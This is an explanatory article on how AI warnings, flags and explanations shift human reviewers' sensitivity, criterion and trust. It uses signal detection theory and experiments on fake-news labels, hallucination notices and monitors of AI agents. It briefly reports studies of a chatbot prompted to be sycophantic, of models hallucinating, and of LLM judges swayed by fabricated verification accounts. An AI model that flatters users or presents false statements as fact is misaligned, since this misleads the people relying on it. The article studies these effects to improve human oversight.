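# How AI warnings and explanations affect human reviewers' judgement and trust

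## What it means to judge better, and what it means to trust more

Warnings and explanations are meant to help people decide whether something is sound. A warning, or flag, marks an item that may be faulty. Facebook, for example, once put warnings on news stories that fact-checkers disputed. An explanation gives reasons, evidence or scores to show why a system issued a warning or an answer, and chatbots now give reasons with many of their answers. Developers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) also run monitors, automated systems that check an AI's outputs, reasoning or actions and flag the suspect ones. A human reviewer then decides whether a flagged item is faulty.

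Most experiments on these aids use news headlines or AI answers, and they share one basic task. A person sees an item, perhaps with a warning or an explanation, and judges whether it is faulty or sound, which the experimenter already knows. "Faulty" covers whatever the person is trying to catch: a false headline, a wrong answer from a chatbot, or real misbehaviour by an AI agent. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating human oversight of AI the same way, as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight that, at its most demanding, requires a person to step in on erroneous outputs and leave good ones alone, so an overseer who rejected everything would fail despite catching every error.

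An item can be faulty or sound, and a reviewer can judge it to be either, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is a faulty item judged faulty, and a miss is a faulty item judged sound. A false alarm is a sound item judged faulty, and a correct rejection is a sound item judged sound. Only two of the four rates are independent, because the hit rate determines the miss rate and the false-alarm rate determines the correct-rejection rate.

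### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The share of a reviewer's judgements that are right can be a misleading measure of how well she judges, because it also depends on how readily she gives one answer over the other. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with two imaginary people who take a memory test for faces. One correctly calls 84% of the old faces old and 84% of the new faces new. The other calls 98% of the old faces old, but also half of the new ones, and so averages 74% correct. On Wixted's analysis their memories are equally good, and the second person is more willing to say "old".

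Agreement with the AI is also a flawed measure of judgement, because a reviewer who accepts every answer agrees perfectly with the system without judging any of the answers.

The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. Quality inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the usual cause is that inspectors become more reluctant to call an item faulty, and industry has adopted remedies that would fail if the cause were that tired inspectors see less well.

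### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s, separates the two things that accuracy mixes. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression, somewhere on a scale, of how wrong it looks. Faulty items look worse on average, but some look fine and some sound items look dubious, so the two ranges overlap. The reviewer must set a cut-off on that scale and judge every item beyond it faulty.

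The theory represents the impressions as two bell curves of equal width, one for sound items and one for faulty ones. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the peaks lie two standard deviations apart and the cut-off sits half a standard deviation above the peak for noise (here, the sound items). About 93% of the faulty items and 31% of the sound ones then fall above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers both rates and lowering it raises both, so hits can increase while false alarms decrease only if the curves overlap less.

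Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between them. Both come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is −1.64. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

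A hit rate of 0.84 means that the reviewer's cut-off lies one standard deviation below the peak for faulty items. A false-alarm rate of 0.16 puts the same cut-off one standard deviation above the peak for sound items. The peaks are therefore two standard deviations apart, so d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2, and the cut-off is midway between them, so c = 0. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A positive c means that she leans towards accepting items as sound, and a negative c means that she leans towards rejecting them.

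### A reviewer who becomes more lenient

A hypothetical reviewer checks 200 AI answers, 100 wrong and 100 right. She rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The system then starts showing an explanation with every answer. In a new batch with the same mix, she rejects 44 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones.

For the first batch, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.10 and c is 0.29. For the second, z(0.44) is −0.151 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.13 and c is 0.72. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a different outcome, in which the explanations do help her see which answers are wrong.

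| | No explanations | With explanations | If explanations had sharpened her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | 60% | 44% | 70% |
| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| All answers accepted (agreement with the AI) | 60% | 73% | 58% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Criterion, c | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

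Her sensitivity stays near 1.1, and the small difference could easily be chance with so few items. Her criterion has shifted, so she now needs stronger signs of error before she rejects an answer. Someone looking only at her accuracy would conclude that the explanations had made her slightly worse at the job, and might conclude from her agreement rate alone that she had come to value the AI more. The direction of the change in accuracy also depends on the mix of items. If one answer in ten were wrong, the same hit and false-alarm rates would raise her accuracy from 78% to 85%.

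A higher criterion isn't necessarily a mistake either. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) relates the best criterion to the good and bad consequences of each outcome. A reviewer is right to be lenient when false alarms have serious consequences and misses have minor ones, but the same leniency is dangerous when wrong answers can do serious harm. Someone still has to decide where the criterion should be, because the theory only measures where the reviewer has set it.

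Real experiments show the same pattern. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy or d′ between people given different kinds of AI help on a word puzzle, but those who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they said "yes, the theme is there". The shift can also be towards suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead of people as judges and gave them increasingly detailed accounts of how another model had supposedly checked its answer. The judges still caught nearly every error, but the most susceptible of them rejected 96% of the correct answers, up from 58%.

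A reviewer who receives a warning should change her criterion. According to the 2023 paper on human responsibility, the best strategy with an alert system is to use two cut-offs, requiring less evidence to call something a fault when the system has raised an alert. If the alerts are mostly right, this raises her hits and reduces her false alarms over the whole batch, so her measured d′ goes up even though she may read each item no better than before. That d′ reflects the reviewer and the warnings together, so an experimenter who wants to know whether she has learned anything has to test her again without warnings.

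### Which item is the signal

The theory calls the thing to be detected the signal and everything else noise. Every calculation here treats the faulty item as the signal, as Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) did for fake news in *Trust It or Not*. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, instead treat true headlines as the signal, so a positive c in their results means a tendency to call headlines false. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, a negative c indicates that tendency.

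Switching to the other convention reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. If right answers were the signal in the invented example, a hit would be a right answer accepted and a false alarm a wrong answer accepted. The first batch would then have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ would still be 1.10, but c would change from 0.29 to −0.29. Some authors also leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, as Wixted's printed version does, and this too reverses its meaning. Readers comparing c across papers should first check what a positive value means.

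### Where the model strains

The claim that d′ is unaffected by the reviewer's leaning depends on two assumptions: the impressions follow normal distributions (the bell curves), and the two curves have the same variance, or width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful assumption, and note that nobody can test either one using only faulty-or-sound judgements.

Faulty items may vary more than sound ones, for instance if some errors are obvious and others subtle. Suppose the curve for wrong answers in the example is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for right ones. A reviewer who starts from the same 60 hits and 20 false alarms, and changes only her cut-off, raising it until false alarms drop to 10, would keep about 48 hits. Her calculated d′ would rise from 1.10 to 1.24, even though she had become no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Small gains in sensitivity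 that come with a large shift in criterion therefore deserve some suspicion.

Perfect scores are also a problem for d′, because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. Researchers usually move the rates slightly away from these extremes. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. The correction has a large effect when there are few items. Someone who judges four faulty and four sound items correctly ends up with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so the highest possible d′ in that experiment is about 2.6.

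The formulas don't account for "unsure" answers, and researchers handle them differently. Seo and colleagues offered "unsure" as the midpoint of a scale and counted it as neither a hit nor a false alarm, which in effect treats it as "sound". In their first experiment, people chose it for over a third of the real headlines when warnings were shown. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise an AI teammate, reports "not sure" answers as a separate category.

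How the analyst counts "unsure" answers can change the result. Suppose the reviewer in the first batch could also say "unsure". She still called 60 wrong and 20 right answers faulty, but was unsure about 20 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. If "unsure" counts as "sound", c is 0.29, as before. If the analyst drops those answers, c is −0.05 and she appears to have no leaning. If "unsure" counts as "faulty", on the view that doubtful items should be checked again, c is −0.42. Her d′ also varies, from 0.84 to 1.24. So if a warning only persuades people to stop saying "unsure", their judgement could appear to have changed. Confidence ratings handle the problem better because each step on the scale acts as a separate cut-off. A full set of ratings also allows a test of whether the two curves are equally wide.

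A last difficulty is that some items are not simply right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A long answer with one bad sentence, for example, is hard to label either way. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by choosing items with a clear right answer, but reviewers at work cannot choose what they review.

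### Reliance is what people do, trust is what they say

In research on AI assistance, over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. Microsoft (2024) defines the goal, appropriate reliance, as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

When the item being judged is the AI's own answer, over-reliance is the miss rate and under-reliance is the false-alarm rate. Once the invented reviewer saw explanations, her over-reliance rose from 40% to 56% and her under-reliance fell from 20% to 10%. Both changes came from the same shift in her criterion, so a study that reported only the fall in under-reliance could present it as a success.

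With a monitor, following the system means judging flagged items faulty and unflagged items sound. A reviewer can over-rely on the monitor by rejecting a sound item that it flagged (a false alarm) or by passing a faulty item that it didn't flag (a miss).

These counts also need a comparison, because a person who accepts a false claim from a chatbot might have believed it anyway. Researchers can measure the AI's effect by including a group that works without it, or by recording what each person thought before seeing its answer.

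Trust is separate from both judgement and reliance. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao notes that reliance, unlike trust, is an action that others can observe. Everyday usage blurs this distinction, and Microsoft describes the danger of relying too much on AI as "over-trusting AI outputs and accepting them even when they are incorrect". Reported trust is only what people say about their trust in a system, usually on a rating scale after the task. These ratings may not match reliance, since a reviewer short of time may follow a system she rates poorly, and one who rates it highly may still check every line. In Seo and colleagues' 2019 experiments, people detected fake news best with one warning but said they trusted a different one most.

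## What a warning label does to judgement

A bare warning label contains a verdict but no reasons. One label that Seo and colleagues tested, "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com", names two fact-checking websites but doesn't explain what is wrong with the headline above it. A reader may believe the headline less because fact-checkers dispute it. She may also read the headline more carefully, or she may overlook or ignore the label.

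Readers may overlook a warning label. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual warnings, which sit on or beside a post, from interstitial warnings, which cover the post until the reader clicks. Readers can scroll past a contextual warning, and they may stop noticing such warnings as they get used to them, or stop believing them after a few false ones. Most of the labels in the experiments below are contextual.

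Labels can also change what people think of unlabelled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) explain why in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In their model, a reader's belief in a headline depends on how plausible she first found it, how likely she thinks it is that fact-checkers looked at it, and how often she thinks they get it wrong.

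Suppose that 100 of 200 headlines are true. Fact-checkers check a random half of the true headlines and a random half of the false ones, misjudge one in ten of each, and label every headline they judge false. They label 45 false headlines and 5 true ones, so a labelled headline has a 10% chance of being true. The unlabelled headlines are 95 true ones and 55 false ones, so an unlabelled headline has a 63% chance of being true, up from 50% before any checking. That chance would be 83% if the fact-checkers had checked nine headlines in ten, and 52% if they had checked one in ten.

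Readers can reasonably trust unlabelled items somewhat more, as long as the checkers are right more often than wrong. But they may trust those items too much if they overestimate how much the checkers have covered.

### Seo, Xiong and Lee's two experiments

Seo and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2018 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After exclusions, the first had 552 participants and the second 624. The experiments used 24 political headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Half were fakes that fact-checking websites had debunked, and half came from major news outlets.

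Each experiment had three phases. In Phase 1, participants judged four fake and four real headlines, and everyone outside the control group saw a warning on each fake one. They then filled in a short questionnaire about themselves and, in Phase 2, judged eight new headlines without warnings. In Phase 3, a week later, those who came back judged sixteen headlines without warnings, half of them new and half from the earlier phases. For every headline, participants said whether they had heard of the story, how accurate they thought it was and whether they would share it.

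The first experiment compared three labels with no label. One label named the two fact-checking websites, one read "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm", and one added "with 97% Accuracy" to that wording. In the second experiment, Seo and colleagues replaced the accuracy figure with a bar chart below the algorithm label, with one bar each for the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the content and the truthfulness of the picture or video. They also removed the source's name from every headline, because 59.2% of participants in the first experiment had picked the source as the biggest influence on their judgements.

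The table gives the results for Phase 1, when the labels were visible. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the share of "accurate" and "unsure" answers for real headlines. The p-values compare each label with no label. The last column shows the share of people who trusted the warning "a lot" or "a great deal".

| Experiment and label | Fakes called false (hits) | Fakes rated "unsure" | Real headlines called false (false alarms) | d′ | p | High trust |
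|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 72.6% | 21.6% | 24.7% | 1.17 | | |
| 1: fact-checkers | 79.2% | 13.8% | 23.8% | 1.37 | .073 | 40.2% |
| 1: algorithm | 71.7% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 1.12 | above .3 | 25% |
| 1: algorithm, "97% accuracy" | 74.5% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 1.34 | .135 | |
| 2: none | 70.1% | 21.1% | 21.0% | 1.20 | | |
| 2: fact-checkers | 73.9% | 18.4% | 20.3% | 1.33 | .242 | 30.6% |
| 2: algorithm | 73.8% | 19.4% | 22.5% | 1.26 | above .3 | 7.5% |
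| 2: algorithm with bar chart | 78.3% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 1.41 | .048 | 11.9% |

In the first experiment, the fact-checker label raised the share of correct judgements from 56.2% to 62% (p = .015), for both fake and real headlines. The two algorithm labels had no significant effect. Almost all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have answered "unsure", and the share of those answers fell from 28.6% to 22.4%. The label did not reduce outright belief in the fake headlines. People rated 7.0% of them accurate with the label and 5.8% without it.

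Seo and colleagues' d′ counts "unsure" as "sound", so a person who moved from "unsure" to "accurate" on a real headline improved their share of correct judgements without changing their d′. This helps to explain why the share of correct judgements rose clearly while d′ did not.

The fact-checker effect did not recur in the second experiment, but this time the bar chart helped. People who saw it called 78.3% of the fake headlines false, compared with 70.1% in the control group, and were no harsher on real headlines. Belief in the fakes also fell from 8.8% to 4.0%, so the chart seems to have swayed some people who would otherwise have believed them, as well as people who were unsure.

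The labels ranked differently on reported trust. In both experiments, people trusted the fact-checker label most, and in the second they reported high trust in it more than twice as often as in the chart. Each participant rated only the label they had seen, so no one compared the labels directly.

### How much the result can bear

Seo and colleagues conclude that a transparent algorithm is critical to helping people detect fake news, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim.

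The researchers, not an algorithm, assigned the labels, putting one on every fake headline and none on the real ones. They also made up the 97% and the bars in the chart. Anyone who had followed the labels exactly would have scored perfectly, with the maximum d′ of about 2.6. The best groups reached 1.37 and 1.41. Both gains are about a seventh of the possible gain, so most people either did not notice the labels or gave them little weight. Phase 1 can't show whether people obeyed the labels or read the headlines better, or what happens when labels are sometimes wrong.

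The p-value of .048 is also weak evidence. Each experiment compared three labels with a control group, which makes six tests of d′ across the two experiments. If no label had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of at least one p-value below .05. A common correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below .017. The chart's gain in the second experiment (0.21) was also nearly the same as the fact-checker label's gain in the first (0.20), although only one of them was statistically significant. These results are not enough to conclude that the chart worked and the fact-checker label did not.

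If the reasons in the chart helped, people who saw the chart should have done better than people who saw the plain algorithm label, but the reported tests compare the chart only with no label. The chart's lead over the plain label was 0.15. The reported statistics imply a standard error of roughly 0.11 for such differences, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

The chart may also have helped by restoring missing information, which has little to do with transparency. The second experiment removed the source, the cue people relied on most, and the chart gave some of that information back with a bar for source reliability. Seo (2023), in *Empirical Studies on Platform-Driven and User-Initiated Methods for Misinformation Correction*, limits the finding to cases where source information is absent.

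Labels that were always right improved detection slightly, but the experiments don't establish which kind of label improves it most.

### How long the effect lasts

The effects on detection disappeared as soon as the labels were removed. In Phase 2, minutes after people had judged the labelled headlines, the control group's d′ was 1.22 in both experiments, while the other groups' ranged from 1.07 to 1.23 in the first and from 1.14 to 1.19 in the second. None of these differences was significant. Because the headlines in Phase 2 were new, this means the labels had not taught people anything general about spotting fakes. The only remaining effect was that people who had seen the chart were slightly more often unsure whether to share a fake (p = .043).

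People might still remember the particular headline a label was attached to. Phase 3 was a weak test of this and showed no such effect. A week later, people in the first experiment recognised 73.2% of the new fake headlines as false, but only 61.2% of those they had seen before. Familiar headlines, both real and fake, seemed truer, and being in a warning group made no difference. Seo and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand in which a single exposure also made headlines seem more accurate a week later, whether or not they had carried a warning.

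The test was weak and could easily have missed a small lasting benefit. Only 225 participants returned in the first experiment and 206 in the second, or about 50 in each group, and only about two of the headlines each person saw again had carried a label. Still, seeing a headline at all makes it more familiar, and that familiarity works against a warning that was shown once and then removed.

### What happens to unlabelled items

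Pennycook and colleagues tested their model's prediction in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 participants each rated the accuracy of 12 false and 12 true headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the warning that Facebook introduced after the 2016 US election. The other group saw no warnings.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of labelled headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating of unlabelled headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This rise, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the effect of the warning and did not differ significantly between true and false headlines. In signal detection terms, people became more lenient towards unlabelled headlines but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

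Both effects were small, probably because many participants did not notice or understand the warning. When the researchers asked some participants in the warning group about headlines without a label, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked and verified them.

The implied truth effect is small, but it matters when labels are rare. When half of the false headlines were labelled, the average rating of all false headlines fell slightly, from 0.220 to 0.208. But if the fall in belief for labelled headlines and the rise for unlabelled ones each stayed the same size, a platform that labelled fewer than about one in five of its false headlines would increase average belief in false headlines. The rise might be smaller, since Bayes' rule predicts that unlabelled headlines gain less when checking is rare, provided readers know how rare it is.

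In the second experiment, the warning was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all social media users willing to share political content there, decided whether they would share each of 32 headlines. Three-quarters of the false headlines carried the stamp, which cut willingness to share those headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%. Willingness rose to 36.2% for false headlines without a stamp and from 40.9% to 44.5% for true headlines.

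A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. For this group, a missing stamp clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline, and the implied truth effect disappeared. It reversed slightly, as this group was less likely than the control group to share unstamped headlines. This strongly supports the model, because only the meaning of a missing stamp had changed.

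According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect survives when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, though, the explanation gave people a good reason to trust the unstamped headlines. Participants learned that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines and that the false ones it found would carry a stamp. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true. People who trusted these headlines more were reasoning well, but they were also more likely to share the four false ones.

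### When the label does not mark errors

In all of these experiments the labels were accurate, so following a label was the same as judging well. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with a label that marks an image as "AI-Generated". Its 1,354 participants judged 24 social media posts, half with true claims and half with false ones. Within each half, six posts had an AI-generated image and six had a human-made one, so an accurate label gave no information about whether the claim was true.

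People treated an AI label on an image as evidence about the claim that came with it. When the experiment included labels, participants caught slightly more of the false claims paired with AI-generated images (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But they also rejected more of the true claims paired with those images and believed more of the false claims paired with ordinary photographs. The last result resembles the implied truth effect, since people apparently took a missing AI label as a sign that the claim was true.

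Overall, d′ was 0.41 in the groups that saw labels and 0.47 in the group that didn't. That difference (p = .046) is as statistically fragile as Seo and colleagues' result, and one of the groups with labels also saw some incorrect labels. The pattern across the four kinds of post is much firmer evidence (p < .001), and it is what one would expect if people judged the claim by the label. Labels did not make them examine the claims more closely. Even so, 75.7% of the people who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

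Experiments on AI-generated text have found weaker effects that vary between studies. In Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, the label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.11 points on six-point scales. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that it did not make the unlabelled headlines more credible. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found lower perceived accuracy in a representative sample of British adults, but few other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans received an AI-written message about public policy, which was about as persuasive with the label as without it.

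When reviewers trust everything with an AI label slightly less, they are shifting their criterion for accepting an item. This improves their judgement only if AI-generated items are wrong more often than the rest.

### A warning on every answer

Chatbots typically carry a standing notice that their answers may be wrong. Because the notice appears on right and wrong answers alike, readers can't use it to identify which answers to doubt, as they can with a label on a single headline. The obvious prediction is that the notice will make people more suspicious of every answer, if it has any effect.

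Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, studied hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They had GPT-3.5 answer general-knowledge questions correctly, and then write two false versions of each answer. The minor version had a subtle fabrication, and the major version had an obvious one, such as replacing "white" with "a brilliant shade of neon green". Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For half of the participants, every answer came with a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that responses may contain inaccurate information.

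| | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Hallucinations detected, no warning | Hallucinations detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning lowered ratings of the false answers but did not change ratings of the correct ones. General suspicion would have lowered all three ratings. The reported statistics are consistent with a drop of about a tenth of a point for correct answers, but hardly more, so the warning probably led people to read more closely.

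The notice may help less under a real chatbot. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, far more than most users would meet, so readers who became more careful quickly benefited. Participants also saw the notice in a short study where their task was to rate accuracy. Someone who has seen the same line under hundreds of mostly correct answers may no longer read it. Even with the warning, people missed about two-thirds of the minor hallucinations and over 40% of the major ones, counting "unsure" as a miss. When they saw the warning, they disliked more of the false answers but were just as willing to share them.

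More specific help may work better. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people who saw warnings tailored to the answer were more accurate than those who saw a standard warning or none. They still answered correctly 81% of the time when the AI's output was heavily hallucinated. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results shown with the answers helped people detect hallucinations. They also rated the language model lower after finding out that it made mistakes.

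Lower trust does not always mean better judgement, however. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic by treating whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat that only identified the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version added a line about the harm this can do.

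The two explicit warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 drop in their trust in the chatbot's performance. The margins of error extend to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided in advance that any effect above 0.15 would be worthwhile. So the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Nobody established who was really in the wrong in each conflict, so a participant who still believed she was in the right may have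 been correct.

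## Explanations attached to a warning

Platforms and researchers have tried adding reasons to warnings because a label alone gives readers nothing to check. They hope readers will accept correct warnings and dismiss incorrect ones.

What an explanation can do depends on what it is about. Some explanations describe how the system works, for instance that an algorithm learns from users' ratings of posts. Others give the reasons for a particular flag, such as an unreliable source or emotive wording. A system can also come with a statement of how often it is wrong.

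A description of the system or its error rate is the same for every item, like a chatbot's standing notice, so it can only change how much weight a reader gives to flags in general and to their absence. Reasons for a particular flag can help her decide whether to overrule it, but only if they look weaker when the flag is wrong. Suppose a system flags 100 items, 20 of them wrongly. If the reasons given for those 20 are as convincing as the reasons for the other 80, they don't help the reader decide which flags to overrule, and she may accept more flags.

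### Bar charts on COVID-19 headlines

The 2019 experiments compared a warning that included a bar chart with no warning, but not with a warning alone. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chart adds to a warning. In three online experiments, 2,692 Mechanical Turk workers each rated 24 COVID-19 headlines from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

Half of the headlines were fake, and all of the fake ones, but none of the real ones, were labelled as disputed by an AI system. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a chart below it with one bar each for the headline's content, source and user comments. The AI system was imaginary, and the researchers chose the bar lengths arbitrarily, giving every chart two short bars and one long one.

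Seo and colleagues compared average ratings and did not report sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c). The nearest equivalent to sensitivity is the gap between the average ratings of real and fake headlines. A shift in criterion moves both averages but does not change the gap.

In the first experiment, the bars were blue and showed credibility. People who saw them gave lower ratings overall than people who saw only the label (4.47 compared with 4.67, p = .010). The drop was statistically significant for real headlines (p = .012) but not for fake ones (p = .080), the opposite of what the researchers wanted. They concluded that the chart affected real news more, but when they tested whether the two drops differed, they found no sign that they did. The simplest reading is that the chart shifted people's criterion, making them slightly more suspicious of all the headlines.

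### Credibility or falsity

Seo and colleagues suspected that the framing was the problem. Earlier research suggests that people give more weight to good points when deciding what to accept, and to bad points when deciding what to reject. A chart of how credible a headline is might therefore conflict with a warning not to believe the headline. In the second experiment, a third group saw red bars that ran from "Less False" to "More False".

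The table shows the average ratings from the second and third experiments. The third is described below.

| Experiment and group | Fake headlines | Real headlines | Gap | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: label only | 3.17 | 5.48 | 2.31 | 5.49 |
| 2: label and credibility bars | 3.22 | 5.41 | 2.19 | 4.98 |
| 2: label and falsity bars | 2.89 | 5.33 | 2.44 | 5.18 |
| 3: system described as unreliable | 2.16 | 5.35 | 3.19 | 4.52 |
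| 3: system described as reliable | 2.14 | 5.68 | 3.54 | 5.21 |

The falsity bars lowered the average rating of fake headlines from 3.17 to 2.89. They also seem to have lowered the rating of real headlines by about half as much, although that drop was not quite significant. The gap between the ratings of real and fake headlines widened by only 0.13 points, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The difference in this gap across the three groups was far from significant (p = .316). The falsity bars may have improved people's judgement somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

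A platform that cares more about fake news than about unfair doubts over real news might still want the falsity bars, because they make people more suspicious of headlines, real or fake. But the drop in belief did not come from better information. The researchers used the same scores for both framings, so a typical falsity chart rated the headline "less false" on two counts out of three. Taken literally, this was weaker evidence against the headline than the credibility chart gave, yet people believed the headline less.

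People were probably reacting to the long bar. When it stood for the content, fake headlines averaged 2.72 with the falsity bars and 3.31 with the credibility bars. The averages were almost the same (3.10 and 3.13) when it stood for the user comments. The colour of the bars can't explain this, because all the falsity bars were red. They evidently read the charts and adjusted their beliefs to scores the researchers had made up.

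### Telling people how reliable the system is

In the third experiment, each of the 968 participants judged half of the headlines after reading that the system "could be pretty unreliable" and would probably make a lot of mistakes. They judged the other half after reading that it was reliable and probably would not make a lot of mistakes. The order varied between participants.

Belief in real headlines rose from 5.35 to 5.68 when people thought the system was reliable, while belief in fake ones hardly changed. Real headlines never carried a label, so the statement about reliability mainly changed how people interpreted the absence of a label. Ratings of fake headlines also fell significantly among people who saw only the label, but not in either group that saw a chart. However, these ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall.

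The gap in belief between real and fake headlines grew by 0.35 points (p < .001). This was the only one of the three experiments in which changing the information about the system clearly improved discrimination. But the warnings were always right, whatever people had read about them, so anyone who relied on them more was bound to do better. If the system had missed half of the fakes, the same reassuring sentence would probably have raised belief in the ones it missed as well.

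Participants also could not find out whether the description was true, because they received no feedback on their answers and neither the "reliable" nor the "unreliable" system made any mistakes. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the description of the system's reliability, and that people who learn about reliability from experience may respond differently.

### Did the charts send people looking for missed fakes?

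Seo and colleagues propose that people learned from the charts what to look for. In their account, readers saw that the system judged headlines by their content, source and comments, applied the same tests to unlabelled headlines, and began to suspect that the system had missed some fakes. Two of the real headlines came from CNN, which some Americans regard as a source of fake news. If they are right, explanations can work against the implied truth effect, in which a missing label makes an item more believable.

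The best evidence that the charts made people worry about missed fakes comes from the first experiment, where the charts lowered belief in headlines that had no chart. The third experiment gives this idea less support. If the charts had caused this worry, hearing that the system was reliable should have reassured the chart groups most, but belief in real headlines rose by similar amounts in all three groups, including the one that saw only labels. The charts also had no significant overall effect on ratings in that experiment.

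The experiments also cannot show whether the implied truth effect occurred, because Seo and colleagues did not include a group without warnings. They left it out because earlier research had already shown that warnings work. Belief in real headlines might have been even lower without warnings.

The comprehension test that participants had to pass could also explain the lower ratings. It included three extra questions for those who would see a chart. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the first experiment ended up with 413 people in the label-only group and 297 in the chart group. If the groups started out equal, chance would almost never produce such an imbalance. The other two experiments had smaller imbalances in the same direction. The test may have removed more of the inattentive or trusting people from the chart groups, and those who remained might have given lower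 ratings even without a chart.

The same doubt applies to the results for trust. In all three experiments, people who saw charts reported less trust in the system than people who saw only the label, by about 0.3 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The trust score also covered how helpful and informative people found the warnings. The statement about reliability had a larger effect, raising trust by 0.69 points, and selection can't explain that result because the same people read both descriptions.

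### Explaining how the labels are made

Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, tested warning labels that explained how the whole warning system works. The imaginary system combined ratings from ordinary users with machine learning, and it labelled every false headline and no true ones. The 1,473 American participants rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines. They saw no labels, plain labels, or labels that each included the same short explanation of the system.

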